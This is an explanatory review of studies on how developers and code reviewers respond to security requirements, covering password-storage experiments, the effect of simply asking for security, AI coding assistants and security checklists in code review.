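# How software engineers respond to safety requirements: the evidence, and what it predicts for AI companies

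## Safety requirements in software work and how researchers study the response

Software engineers work under many safety requirements, which are instructions, rules or laws meant to protect people from the software, whether they concern security, privacy, accessibility or the safety of AI systems. For example, a bank tells its developers to keep thieves out of customers' accounts, data protection law limits what an app may collect, and accessibility law obliges public bodies to build websites that blind people can use. An intervention is something that a company, regulator or researcher does to make engineers meet a safety requirement, such as introducing a checklist, an inspection or a bonus. AI companies now publish their own safety requirements, and the longer record of ordinary software work is a reasonable place to look for evidence of how their engineers will respond.

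*The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* (Rauf, Petre and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 report by the software-testing company Veracode, in which 70% of the applications reviewed did not address the most critical concerns on a free security list. Nobody knows what the share would have been without the list, so the figure does not prove that the list is useless. Measuring the list's effect requires a comparison and some idea of where in an engineer's working day a requirement could have made a difference.

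### The life of a code change

Suppose an online shop has a page where customers can see their past orders, and the web address of each order ends in a number. If the code doesn't check that the order belongs to the person logged in, anyone can change the number and read a stranger's purchases and home address. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. Assal and Chiasson (2018), in *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, interviewed a developer whose team had found a similar flaw in its own product. They spoke to 13 developers about 15 teams, each at a different North American company, and examined whether and how the teams addressed security at six stages of their work.

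The work begins with a task description, such as "let customers see past orders". A safety requirement can be added to that description ("only their own") or come from threat modelling, in which the team works out who might attack the feature and how. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, says that few of the usual models for organising development cover security in detail, so companies generally have to add it. It also says that the same level of security costs less the earlier a team deals with it. Its advice includes writing the requirements down, checking them at gates (points that code or a product must pass before it can go forward) and periodically reviewing every approved exception.

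Next the developer writes the code, usually on top of a framework, a body of ready-made code for common jobs. The requirement can enter through the company's coding rules, the developer's own knowledge, or a safe default, which is a tool or language set up so that the ordinary way of using it is safe. A framework that showed each record only to its owner would protect the order page even if the developer never thought about the problem, provided nobody worked around the framework. One of Assal and Chiasson's interviewees had colleagues who did work around theirs. The developer then tries the code out, and could log in as one customer and ask for another's order.

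*Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes the automated checks and human review that a code change goes through at Google. When an engineer uploads a change, static analysis checks the code for likely faults without running it. When the engineer asks for a review, further checks run, and a failure there blocks the change. In code review, another engineer then reads the change and comments on it. The first engineer answers each open comment by altering the code or just by replying. Once the reviewer approves, the change joins the company's shared code if the last automatic checks find nothing wrong. A requirement can therefore be written into an analyser or a blocking check, or left to the reviewer to apply. In an emergency, the engineer can force the change through and get the review afterwards.

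Before release, testers or outside consultants may examine the whole product. In one of Assal and Chiasson's teams the developers could dispute the testers' findings but could not dismiss them without a justification. Another team tested for security only when it expected an outside audit. Counting up Assal and Chiasson's ratings of the 15 teams gives this picture:

| Stage | Team actively considered security | Considered it inconsistently | Ignored it or skipped the stage | No data |
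|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Writing the code | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Developer's own tests | 1 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Automated analysis | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Code review | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Testing after development | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Fifteen teams are too few to represent the industry, but these teams worked on security least often at the design stage, when Booth and colleagues would expect it to take the least effort. They commonly worked on it in the final tests, when fixing a flaw means revising finished work.

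### Why engineers neglect safety requirements

The order page still works without the ownership check, so customers see their orders, the demonstration goes well and the team moves on. Nobody notices the missing check, just as a sighted developer does not notice that a button has no label for a blind user's screen reader. People press for features and deadlines, but often nobody has asked for the check. Many of Assal and Chiasson's interviewees said that security was not their responsibility, and some said that their companies did not expect them to know anything about it. One who had security training explained that a broken feature came back to the developer who wrote it, whereas a developer could "get away with" a security bug. Another developer asked managers why the team did nothing about security and was told that the company was not focusing on it at the moment.

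Some developers know about a flaw and write it anyway. Rauf and colleagues, a team that included psychologists, looked for explanations in 29 empirical studies published between 2009 and 2019, selected from 9,320 search results. In these studies they found 101 factors that get in the way of secure code. Merging duplicates left 28, of which 17 lie within the developer, such as a habit or an outdated belief, and 11 in the surroundings, such as a tight budget or a confusing tool. They then sorted the factors by whether the developer lacks knowledge, attention or intention.

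Developers with a knowledge deficit want to write secure code and are thinking about it, but have the facts wrong. Some confuse encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse, with hashing, which is designed to be irreversible. Training or better documentation should help them.

In an attention deficit, by contrast, the developer knows about the flaw and means to avoid it, but loses sight of it partway through the job. Psychologists call it goal neglect when someone disregards part of a task that they understood and still remember. Working memory is limited, so a developer who is busy getting orders to sort by date may not think about who is asking to see them. In one experiment that Rauf and colleagues cite, 53% of participants failed to connect vulnerabilities they knew about with the task they were doing. Forgetting to remove a shortcut added for testing is also an attention deficit.

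A developer with an intention deficit leaves security out or puts it off more or less deliberately, sometimes because they think it is somebody else's job. Rauf and colleagues point to deadlines, customers who will not pay for security, and security tools that developers must formally request, and they dispute the idea that developers simply do not care. Psychologists have long known that people often fail to act on good intentions when circumstances get in the way. They also distinguish what a group approves of from what its members do, and a new developer who hears security praised but never sees anyone practise it is likely to neglect it too.

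The lack of any explicit expectation that code be secure is a factor in both attention and intention. A developer whom nobody has asked for secure code may forget about security or conclude that it is not part of the job. Prompting, or explicitly telling a developer to do a task securely or with privacy in mind, could therefore work as a reminder or as a signal of what the employer wants, whereas a lecture on vulnerabilities provides neither. Experiments on password storage show that prompting makes a difference. Which mechanism is at work matters in practice, because a reminder has to come at the right moment, while a signal has to be believable.

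The catalogue is more useful for suggesting explanations than for ranking them. Rauf and colleagues did not grade the quality of the 29 studies, and they left out studies that tested a particular intervention, so a factor's inclusion does not show how much insecure code it accounts for or what would remove it. They also mention evidence that developers sometimes write secure code for social reasons, without thinking about security, which does not fit the scheme well.

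### Four outcomes

Developers can understand a risk without intending to fix it, or intend to fix it without doing so, so it matters whether a study measured awareness, stated intention, action or the safety of the product. For the order page, awareness means that the developer can explain what happens when someone alters the number. A stated intention is a promise to add the ownership check, and the action is adding it. The product is safer when strangers can no longer read the orders.

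Any of these can occur without the next. The developer who could "get away with" security bugs had taken an online course on web attacks and played with the testing tools, but never ran them on the team's own software. Developers can also act but leave a gap, as when a developer protects the order page and forgets the link that downloads the invoice. And a product can become safer without any change in awareness. In Assal and Chiasson's study, a developer said security "sort of comes for free" at a company where a tool blocked code that broke certain rules from compiling.

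A training course that raises quiz scores has only been shown to affect awareness. Evidence about what engineers do deserves more weight, and evidence about the products they build deserves still more. Even when researchers study products, they mostly count known flaws and can rarely count the people a flaw would have harmed.

### How researchers find out

Stol and Fitzgerald, in *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research*, argue that researchers want three things from a study: results that hold for developers generally, precise control over what happens, and a realistic setting. No method maximises all three, and improving one means giving up some of the others.

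Laboratory tasks give researchers the most control. Researchers give developers a small programming job and vary one thing, such as whether the instructions mention security, so the cause of any difference between the groups is clear. The main weakness is a lack of realism, since participants have no product to ship and no colleagues waiting. *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (2025), which studied how C programmers cope with a new security-focused processor design, had nine participants and acknowledges that its code samples may not resemble what developers meet in practice.

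An online experiment sets the same kind of task remotely and can reach more people. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an earlier one with 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. But researchers are less sure who is taking part and under what conditions they work. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), researchers hired developers through a freelance marketplace, and they acknowledge that these developers may not represent the profession. Scoring was also difficult because automatic detectors miss many security mistakes and raise false alarms, so two researchers judged every submission by hand.

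In a field experiment, researchers change something for teams doing their normal work and measure what follows. The setting is real, but other conditions in the company also vary. Stol and Fitzgerald discuss a field experiment that used a company's project data to estimate the effects of coaching and of seating people together. Differences in talent, technology or national culture between the projects could also have affected the results. Where a company permits it, assigning teams to the change at random makes such differences less likely to be correlated with the change.

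Other researchers analyse the records of code changes, comments and warnings that software projects already keep, without involving the engineers. These records can cover millions of real decisions, but they seldom contain the reasons. A team that chose to adopt a security tool may also have been more careful than others to begin with, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate. Finding the right records is difficult too. *Investigating Developer-Reported Software Security Testing Challenges* (2026) searched a programmers' question-and-answer site by keyword, and acknowledges that keywords miss relevant questions and return irrelevant ones.

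Inspection data come from regulators, app stores or researchers who check finished products against a rule. They are valuable because they bear directly on the fourth outcome. Their main weakness is that they show the result but not its cause. A website may pass because its owner feared the law, or because the supplier of its template happened to fix a fault. Inspections also find only the failures that their tests can detect.

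To learn why engineers respond as they do, researchers have to ask them, and interviews and surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to say. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) lists memory bias as a threat to its results, along with recruitment through social media and internal mailing lists, which misses developers who use neither. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) draws on 19 interviews at 12 German companies and says this is too few to generalise statistically or to prove causes. Assal and Chiasson interviewed one person per team, so their table shows what 13 people reported.

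It makes sense to combine methods. *Modern Code Review*, a study of Google, combines 12 interviews and 44 survey responses with the logs of nine million reviewed changes. Researchers can use the logs to see what engineers did and the interviews to suggest why.

### Odds ratios and fix rates

Odds ratios can make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose researchers prompt 20 developers to think about security and 12 of them write a safe order page, while only 6 of 20 unprompted developers do. The probabilities of success are 60% and 30%, so the prompted developers are twice as likely to succeed. Odds are successes divided by failures, which gives 12/8, or 1.5, for the prompted group and 6/14, or about 0.43, for the unprompted group. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 3.5. Reading this as "three and a half times as likely" badly overstates the effect. When the outcome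 is rare, the two ratios are nearly equal. With 2 successes in 100 against 1 in 100, the odds ratio is 2.02 and the ratio of probabilities is 2. Researchers report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them.

The fix rate is the share of reported problems that engineers repair, so it excludes flaws the tool doesn't report. If a tool reports 50 problems and engineers repair 35, the fix rate is 70%. A tool that reports only the likeliest problems might report 10, of which engineers repair 9. Its fix rate would be 90%, but it would lead to 26 fewer repairs. The rate also depends on how and when engineers receive warnings, and it falls when they correctly ignore false alarms.

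## Password storage experiments: what developers do when nobody asks for security

Prompting developers takes only one sentence in a task description. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, reported the first of a series of experiments that tested prompting on a common job, storing the passwords of a website's users. Most people would expect a developer to see that this job involves security, so if developers need prompting here, they probably need it for less obvious requirements too.

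### How to store a password

A website can check a password at login without storing the password itself. It can hash the password, which irreversibly converts it into another string, and store only that string. At login, it hashes whatever the visitor types and compares the two strings. Someone who steals the database then gets hashes rather than passwords.

The thief can still hash a list of common passwords and look for matches. If two customers chose the same password, their hashes are identical and one correct guess opens both accounts. To prevent this, the website adds a different random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing and stores it next to the result. The thief then has to attack every account separately. Ordinary hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-256 are also very fast, which helps a thief make millions of guesses, so secure storage uses a deliberately slow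 function. PBKDF2 and bcrypt repeat their calculation a thousand times or more, a delay that a customer logging in will hardly notice. Argon2 also uses a lot of memory, which limits how many guesses the thief can run at once.

The researchers scored each solution out of seven, with one point each for hashing, using a salt, a random salt, a long enough salt, a long enough hash, enough repetitions and a function that needs a lot of memory. Six points met the industry standard. They also used a much lower pass mark, calling a solution "secure" if it hashed the password at all. A single round of unsalted MD5 scores one point and still passes. The counts of secure solutions below use this lower mark unless stated otherwise.

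### Forty students

*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the first study from 20 computer science students to 40. Each student received €100 and had up to eight hours in a laboratory to add user registration to a half-finished social network. The researchers told half of the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use.

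They also divided each half between two frameworks, Spring and JSF. Spring has built-in password hashing, but developers have to know about it and choose to use it. With JSF, developers have to write the hashing themselves or find a library.

None of the 20 unprompted students stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 prompted students did. Only two unprompted students tried, compared with 14 prompted students. One of those two got hashing to work, then accidentally deleted some code and could not get it working again. Prompted students were seven times as likely to try (70% against 10%), an odds ratio of about 19. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 3 to 220, so the effect is clearly large, but a sample of 40 is too small to estimate its size precisely.

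Spring made no difference among the unprompted students, as all ten who used it stored the passwords insecurely. Among the prompted students, seven of ten produced a secure solution with Spring and five of ten with JSF. All seven Spring solutions scored six points, while the JSF solutions ranged from two to six. That gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, but it suggests that a good tool helps developers who are already looking for one. Spring's feature does nothing until the developer calls it, so it is not a safe default. When Naiakshina and colleagues chose the frameworks, they looked for one that would hash passwords unless the developer turned hashing off, but found none.

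All 12 students with secure solutions had copied the security code from websites. Earlier researchers had blamed copying for insecure code, but Naiakshina and colleagues present this result as evidence that copying can help. It is weak evidence that copying makes code more secure, since students who had already decided to hash the passwords would naturally look up how to do it.

Eight of the unprompted students said they did not know that hashing and salting mattered for passwords, and two thought their passwords were safe although they had done nothing to protect them. Three said they put functionality first, two said security was not part of the task, and three knew security was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. So about half lacked the knowledge, and most of the others had it but did not use it. Some may have claimed more or less knowledge than they had, to avoid embarrassment.

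Prompting seems to help both when developers don't know about hashing and when they know about it but don't use it. Those who know about it learn that the client wants it, and the others learn that there is something to look up. In the first study, some students with very little security knowledge wrote secure code, while others who understood the subject well did not apply what they knew.

Even so, eight of the 20 students who were prompted to store passwords securely failed to do so. Six of the eight never attempted it, and all six blamed technical problems with the rest of the task. They had left security until last, even though it was the stated purpose of the study.

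### Freelancers who believed the job was real

Of the 28 students without a secure solution, 15 said they would have produced one for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that claim by posing as a sports photo-sharing company. They built a website for the company, said that its developer had just left, and hired 43 freelancers through Freelancer.com to finish the registration code in JSF. They offered some €100 and others €200, and later paid everyone €200. One freelancer suspected that the job was part of a study, so the researchers left that person out of the statistics.

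In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers prompted for security stored the passwords securely, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't prompted. The unprompted freelancers did slightly better than the students, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Many freelancers said it was up to the client to ask for security. Of the 30 who said they store passwords securely even without instructions, 14 had first submitted an insecure solution, so what developers say they would do is a poor guide to what they do here.

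The effect of prompting looks smaller against the industry standard of six points. Going by the individual scores, 5 of the 21 prompted freelancers reached it, compared with 2 of the 21 unprompted. Among the students, 9 of the 20 prompted reached it, helped by the Spring framework, compared with none of the 20 unprompted. Prompting got most freelancers to do something about security, but their methods were often long out of date. Five of the 13 "secure" solutions in the prompted group used a single round of unsalted MD5.

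When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers, posing as the client, asked whether the freelancer could also store them securely. Eighteen freelancers received this message, and 12 added hashing. Half of the 18 needed little more than three hours. One called it a piece of cake and added MD5 in ten minutes, while another asked for an extra €20.

The other six had misunderstood what secure storage is. Three of them used Base64, as five freelancers had done in their first submissions. Base64 writes data in a limited set of characters so that systems built for text can handle it. It turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", and anyone can turn it back in a moment because there is no key. One freelancer defended it as "very tough to decrypt". Across both rounds, another six freelancers encrypted the passwords, so anyone who finds the key can read them all. Almost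 all of these six had built the key from the website's name.

These freelancers thought they had met the requirement, so repeating it would not have helped. Four of the eight who used Base64 were in the prompted group. A client with no security training would probably have accepted their work, because the passwords in the database looked scrambled.

### Objections to the experiments

Students might be poor stand-ins for professionals. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) describes a further study with developers employed at companies, who stored passwords more securely than the students or the freelancers. Their behaviour still varied with prompting, and they too did better with Spring than with JSF. Naiakshina and her colleagues conclude that students are suitable for comparing experimental conditions.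 Students are a bad guide to how much insecure code professionals write, so the zero out of 20 is not a sound estimate of that.

In *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) look back on the series and report that asking for security raised the odds of secure storage up to 30-fold, far more than the choice of library did.

People may also behave differently when they know they are in a study. The company developers knew, because the researchers thought it unrealistic to hire them for a small job under false pretences. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) checked whether this mattered by repeating the freelancer experiment and telling participants it was research. Fifteen of 22 prompted freelancers and 5 of 21 unprompted ones submitted secure solutions, close to the 13 and 4 of 21 in the deception study.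 Danilova and colleagues conclude that the deception had no large effect. This is fairly good evidence against the students' excuse that they would have taken more care over a real job.

Low pay is harder to rule out as an explanation for insecure storage. In the deception study, 11 of 22 freelancers offered €200 and 6 of 20 offered €100 stored passwords securely at first. The difference was not statistically significant, but Naiakshina and colleagues point out that a study this small could only detect large effects.

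Freelancers were more likely to accept the job when it paid more and less likely when the description asked for security. With the security request, 11 of 31 accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. Without it, 12 of 18 accepted €100 and 11 of 14 accepted €200. Overall, about half accepted with the request and nearly three quarters without it. If the people who declined were those least comfortable with security, the prompted group was more capable to begin with, and the experiment exaggerates the effect of prompting. The student experiment is less open to this problem because the researchers recruited both groups with the same description.

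The length of the task matters as well. In the online experiment with 307 GitHub users mentioned earlier, the password task was to complete a single function. Nobody asked for security, yet only 17.4% stored the passwords in plain text. Naiakshina and colleagues note that these developers were more experienced than their students, but think that the short, direct task probably played a part. A short task may therefore understate how often developers neglect security in a normal working day, when it competes with everything else they have to build.

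In a normal workplace, though, reviewers, testers or coworkers might notice a plain-text password, and Ryan and colleagues count their absence from the experiments as a weakness. Reviewers may need prompting too, since Naiakshina and colleagues found a similar effect when 44 freelancers reviewed insecure password code.

These experiments don't show how often employers ask for security. In a survey that closed in January 2022, Ryan and colleagues questioned 962 people who code regularly, and they estimate that more than half of the respondents' workplaces may have a poor security culture. Just over 60% of respondents had never been offered training in software security or privacy. Even in workplaces that followed all 12 security practices in the survey, 59% of developers spent about two hours a week or less on security. The respondents were volunteers who came mostly through posts by well-known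 programmers, so these figures may not hold for the industry.

### Writing a specification first

Employers might hope to avoid asking for each requirement separately, since constant reminders can wear people out and a developer who stops to plan may remember security unaided. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues tested whether planning helps. They paid 138 developers from the recruitment site Prolific £5 each to write code, or a sketch of code, to store a password. They asked about half to write a specification first, in any form they liked, and did not mention security to either group.

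On the same seven-point scale, the 61 developers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03 and the other 77 averaged 0.47. The difference was statistically significant but small, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.17. This means that if you picked one developer at random from each group, the one from the specification group would be 17 percentage points more likely to have the higher score than the lower one. In the specification group, 44% scored above zero, compared with 34% in the other group. Only two of the 138 developers reached six points, both in the specification group.

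There are reasons to doubt even this small effect. More than half of the developers in the comparison group said they had written a specification anyway. When Hallett and colleagues compared everyone who reported writing one with everyone who did not, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some participants also misread the task, and 15 of them only checked that the password contained a suitable mix of characters. Still, the low scores show that a short task is not enough to make people think of hashing. Planning may help developers recall what they know, but they can't learn from it that the client wants security, and many of these developers were already confident in their methods.

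### Asking AI coding tools for security

An AI tool that can store passwords securely might make prompting the developer unnecessary. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 80 freelancers, who knew it was research, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 20. One group got no special instructions, one had to use an AI tool of their choice, one had to store the passwords securely, and one had to do both. The researchers then asked anyone whose submission stored passwords in plain text to make it secure. The first two columns below come from counting the individual results.

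| Instructions | Hashed the password at first | Reached six points at first | Mean first score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store securely | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Telling freelancers to use AI did not help unless they were also asked for security. Those who were not asked for it mostly asked the tools how to get the registration working, and the tools answered that question. In a smaller laboratory study by the same team, a student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. The answer also recommended bcrypt, but the student adopted only the other suggestions.

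Asking for security late worked at least as well as asking at the start. The group given no security instructions at first ended with a mean of 5.2, higher than the groups told about security from the start. This is encouraging for anyone who checks finished work, but they have to look at the database and recognise that the passwords are stored in plain text.

Yardim and colleagues also conclude that AI tools improve security when developers are given both the instruction to use AI and the one about security. In that group, all 13 freelancers who used an AI tool hashed the password in their first submission, compared with only one of the seven who did not. But the freelancers chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI, and those who ignored it may simply have been more likely to ignore instructions, including the one about security.

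Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, studied the prompts that developers write. Twelve developers used GPT-5.2 to build parts of a user-management system, prompting it however they liked. They then received training in how to write security into a prompt, for example by stating who may do what, which inputs to check and how to handle errors. Afterward, they built a comparable set of features from scratch.

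The two researchers who reviewed the code found 162 weaknesses before the training and 111 after it, a fall of 31% that still left about nine per developer. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Because the training combined lessons with a template for prompts, the study also cannot show what a plain request for security would achieve. Kharma and colleagues also cite research in which the experimenters wrote the prompts. Some wordings reduced vulnerabilities substantially, but the effect depended on the model and the task.

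The freelancers in the password study used tools from early 2024, and GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so newer models may well make fewer mistakes. A tool that writes the whole registration feature and hashes the password unasked would be a safe default, and prompting would matter less for this job. Prompting may still matter where the right answer depends on what the client wants. The largest improvement after the training, 53%, was in weaknesses in controlling who may see or change which records, the same kind of flaw as the order page that shows a stranger's purchases. A model cannot reliably guess those access rules if the developer leaves them out of the prompt.

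## Security checklists in code review

Code review gives a company a second chance to catch a flaw, but the reviewer may forget about security just as the developer did. One remedy is to give reviewers a security checklist. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free security guidance, offers one with 78 items. A checklist reminds reviewers to think about security and gives them specific things to look for. If most of the benefit comes from the reminder, a single sentence would work as well as the list. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separates the two effects.

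### One sentence against a checklist

The researchers recruited developers online without revealing that the study was about security, and used the results of 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed the same 160-line Java change, which let people register for a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities in it.

The first was that when a database command failed, the program's error handling wrote the whole command to a log file, including the user's email address and plain-text password, so anyone able to read the log could take over the account. The second was that the program hashed passwords with MD5, an outdated function that several freelancers also chose in the password experiments. A reviewer can find the logged password by following what goes into the error message, but has to know already that MD5 is a poor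 choice to spot the second flaw.

Braz and colleagues randomly divided the reviewers into four groups. They gave the first group no special instructions. They told the second group that they were interested in security issues, and explained what a vulnerability is. The third group got the same instruction and a 22-item checklist adapted from OWASP's, which included some items irrelevant to the change, as a real checklist would. The fourth group got the instruction and a checklist of seven items, all relevant. Both checklists covered both flaws, and the review software warned anyone who left items unanswered. The seven-item checklist was better than a company could normally produce, because the researchers knew which flaws the code contained.

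| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, plus 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, plus 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The published table gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. Across the three instructed groups, 46% of reviewers found the logged password and 62% found MD5. Neither checklist produced a statistically significant gain over the instruction alone.

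The groups were too small to rule out a benefit from the checklists. On MD5, the reviewers with the seven-item checklist did 7 percentage points better than those with only the instruction, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 13 points worse to 28 points better. Braz and colleagues calculated that they needed 143 participants to test the effect of the instruction, but only 117 people took part in the comparison between the instruction and the checklists. Still, all three instructed groups did equally well on the logged password, so if the checklists helped at all, they probably helped much less than the instruction did.

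### What "eight times more likely" means

*Less is More* describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This figure is an odds ratio, and the difference in probability is considerably smaller.

Each reviewer had two chances to find a flaw. The 33 uninstructed reviewers found one in 8 of 66 chances (12%), and the 117 instructed reviewers found one in 127 of 234 (54%). The probability of finding a flaw was about 4.5 times as high with the instruction. The odds were 0.14 (8/58) without the instruction and 1.19 (127/107) with it, an odds ratio of 8.6.

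The result is similar if you count reviewers instead of chances to find a flaw. Eight of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (24%) found at least one flaw, compared with 84 of the 117 instructed reviewers (72%). Instructed reviewers were three times as likely to find one, with an odds ratio of 8.0.

Ratios also exaggerate the difference in how much the instruction helped with each flaw. Instructed reviewers were about three times as likely to find MD5 and 15 times as likely to find the logged password. But only one uninstructed reviewer found the logged password, and if one more had, the ratio would have been about 8. The gains in percentage points were nearly the same, 41 for MD5 and 43 for the logged password. Percentage points are more useful to a company deciding whether to ask reviewers to look for security flaws, because they show how many more reviewers would catch each one.

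### Why reviewers missed the flaws

After the review, Braz and colleagues revealed both flaws and asked participants why they had or hadn't found them. Uninstructed reviewers most often said they missed the logged password because they were focusing on something other than security. The only one who found it worked at a bank that emailed staff warnings about sensitive data in logs, so this reviewer had already had some prompting from their employer.

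The uninstructed reviewers said they missed the MD5 flaw mainly because they lacked knowledge or experience. Three said that finding such flaws was not their responsibility, and one of these assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Four had made wrong assumptions about the code.

Among the reviewers who received only the instruction, just one said they missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something else. Others said they had overlooked it or didn't know enough to recognise it. Seven said they missed MD5 because they lacked knowledge or experience. The instruction seems to have reduced most of the inattention but not the lack of knowledge. However, the reviewers gave these explanations after seeing the answer, and it is less embarrassing to say you weren't looking for a flaw than to say you wouldn't have recognised it.

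The checklists didn't make up for reviewers' lack of knowledge either. One reviewer who had a checklist and missed MD5 had "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". A question about an algorithm's strength is little use to a reviewer who is confident in the wrong answer. A few reviewers looked up MD5 after reading the checklist, which is probably the most that a short question can achieve.

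Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it helped. Some had gone back to the error handling after reading the item about it. Yet the groups with a checklist found the logged password no more often than the group without one. Perhaps the people who felt helped would have found the password anyway, or the checklist distracted as many reviewers as it helped. A few reviewers read the checklist only after finishing their review or ignored it.

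Reviewers were more likely to find the logged password if they spent longer on the task or said they considered vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Years of professional experience made no clear difference.

### The people who left

Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end. Braz and colleagues then removed 15 more who showed signs of not doing the task properly, leaving 29% of the original visitors. Those who stayed were probably more patient and more interested in code review than the average developer, so a company should not expect its reviewers to do as well.

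Dropout is less of a problem for the comparison between groups, provided that each group lost similar people. A long checklist might have driven away the least patient reviewers, but the final groups ranged only from 33 to 41 people and did not differ significantly in experience. If impatient reviewers did give up on the checklists, the checklist groups ended up with more careful people, which would normally make a checklist look better than it is. Dropout is therefore not a good explanation for why the checklists failed to help.

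### Telling reviewers that a flaw is there

A year earlier, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) had given reviewers a stronger prompt. Its 146 participants reviewed a change to software that manages employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the change allowed SQL injection. The program pasted whatever a user typed straight into a database command, so a user who typed a fragment of a command could change what the database did. For the other 66, the program accepted any whole number, and a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from failing to check the user's input and are easy to fix. Textbooks describe SQL injection, but the missing number check has no famous example.

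In the first review, 52 of 80 people found the SQL injection flaw, and 14 of 66 noticed that a number check was missing. The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection flaw, 13 now found it, and most of them said they had needed the reminder to focus on security. Of the 52 who had not noticed the missing number check, only 7 now did. In all, 60 people never found their flaw, 45 of them in the number check group.

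No group looked again without a warning, so some of the improvement could come from the second look itself. The change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people reported in their first review and nobody reported in the second. This suggests that a second look alone had little effect, but only weakly, since by then everyone was looking for a vulnerability. Some of the people who never found the missing number check had decided that the ordinary bug was the vulnerability.

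The warning was about as strong as a prompt can be, because it told reviewers for certain that there was something to find. It worked fairly well for a famous flaw and badly for an obscure one. A checklist might add more for the obscure flaw. An item such as "does the code reject negative numbers?" needs no special knowledge to answer, and it might have helped many of the 45. Neither flaw in the 2022 experiment tests this properly, because recognizing the MD5 flaw requires specific knowledge, and many instructed reviewers could spot the logged password without a list.

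A company might also worry that reviewers who are told to look for one thing will miss others. *First Come First Served* (2022) tested a similar fear by showing reviewers an existing comment about a bug. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the comment did not make reviewers look for more bugs of that type and overlook others. A comment on one bug is a milder intervention than an instruction to review for security, so the result is only partly reassuring.

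### Studies in which checklists helped

Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with little experience or from comparisons in which nobody received a plain instruction. Braz and colleagues cite *The Effect of Checklist in Code Review for Inexperienced Students* (Rong, Li and colleagues, 2012), an experiment that found evidence that checklists can guide students through a review. Chong, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2021), in *Assessing the Students’ Understanding and their Mistakes in Code Review Checklists*, suggest that checklists help because reviewing code can overload inexperienced students, and a checklist directs them to the issues that matter. A professional who reviews code every day presumably needs this guidance less.

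Even with students, the results are mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one experiment in which undergraduates with a checklist found more defects than undergraduates without one and raised half as many false alarms. They also cite *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009), which found no significant difference between students with and without a checklist.

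Strickroth (2026), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, analysed 622 reviews in which students in a first-semester programming course in Munich judged whether other students' solutions were correct. Students with a checklist recognised 45% of the faulty solutions, and students with no support recognised 33%. But their overall accuracy was about the same (61% against 60%), and the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant. The median review took 286 seconds with a checklist and 169 without. The groups also reviewed different mixes of exercises, so the 12-point gap in spotting faulty solutions may have little to do with the checklist.

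All of these students had to say whether each solution was correct, so they already knew what to look for, as the instructed reviewers did in the 2022 experiment. In an ordinary workplace, a security checklist may be the first time anyone has asked reviewers to think about security, and being asked could by itself produce a large improvement. Braz and colleagues could not measure this effect because they had no group that received a checklist without the instruction.

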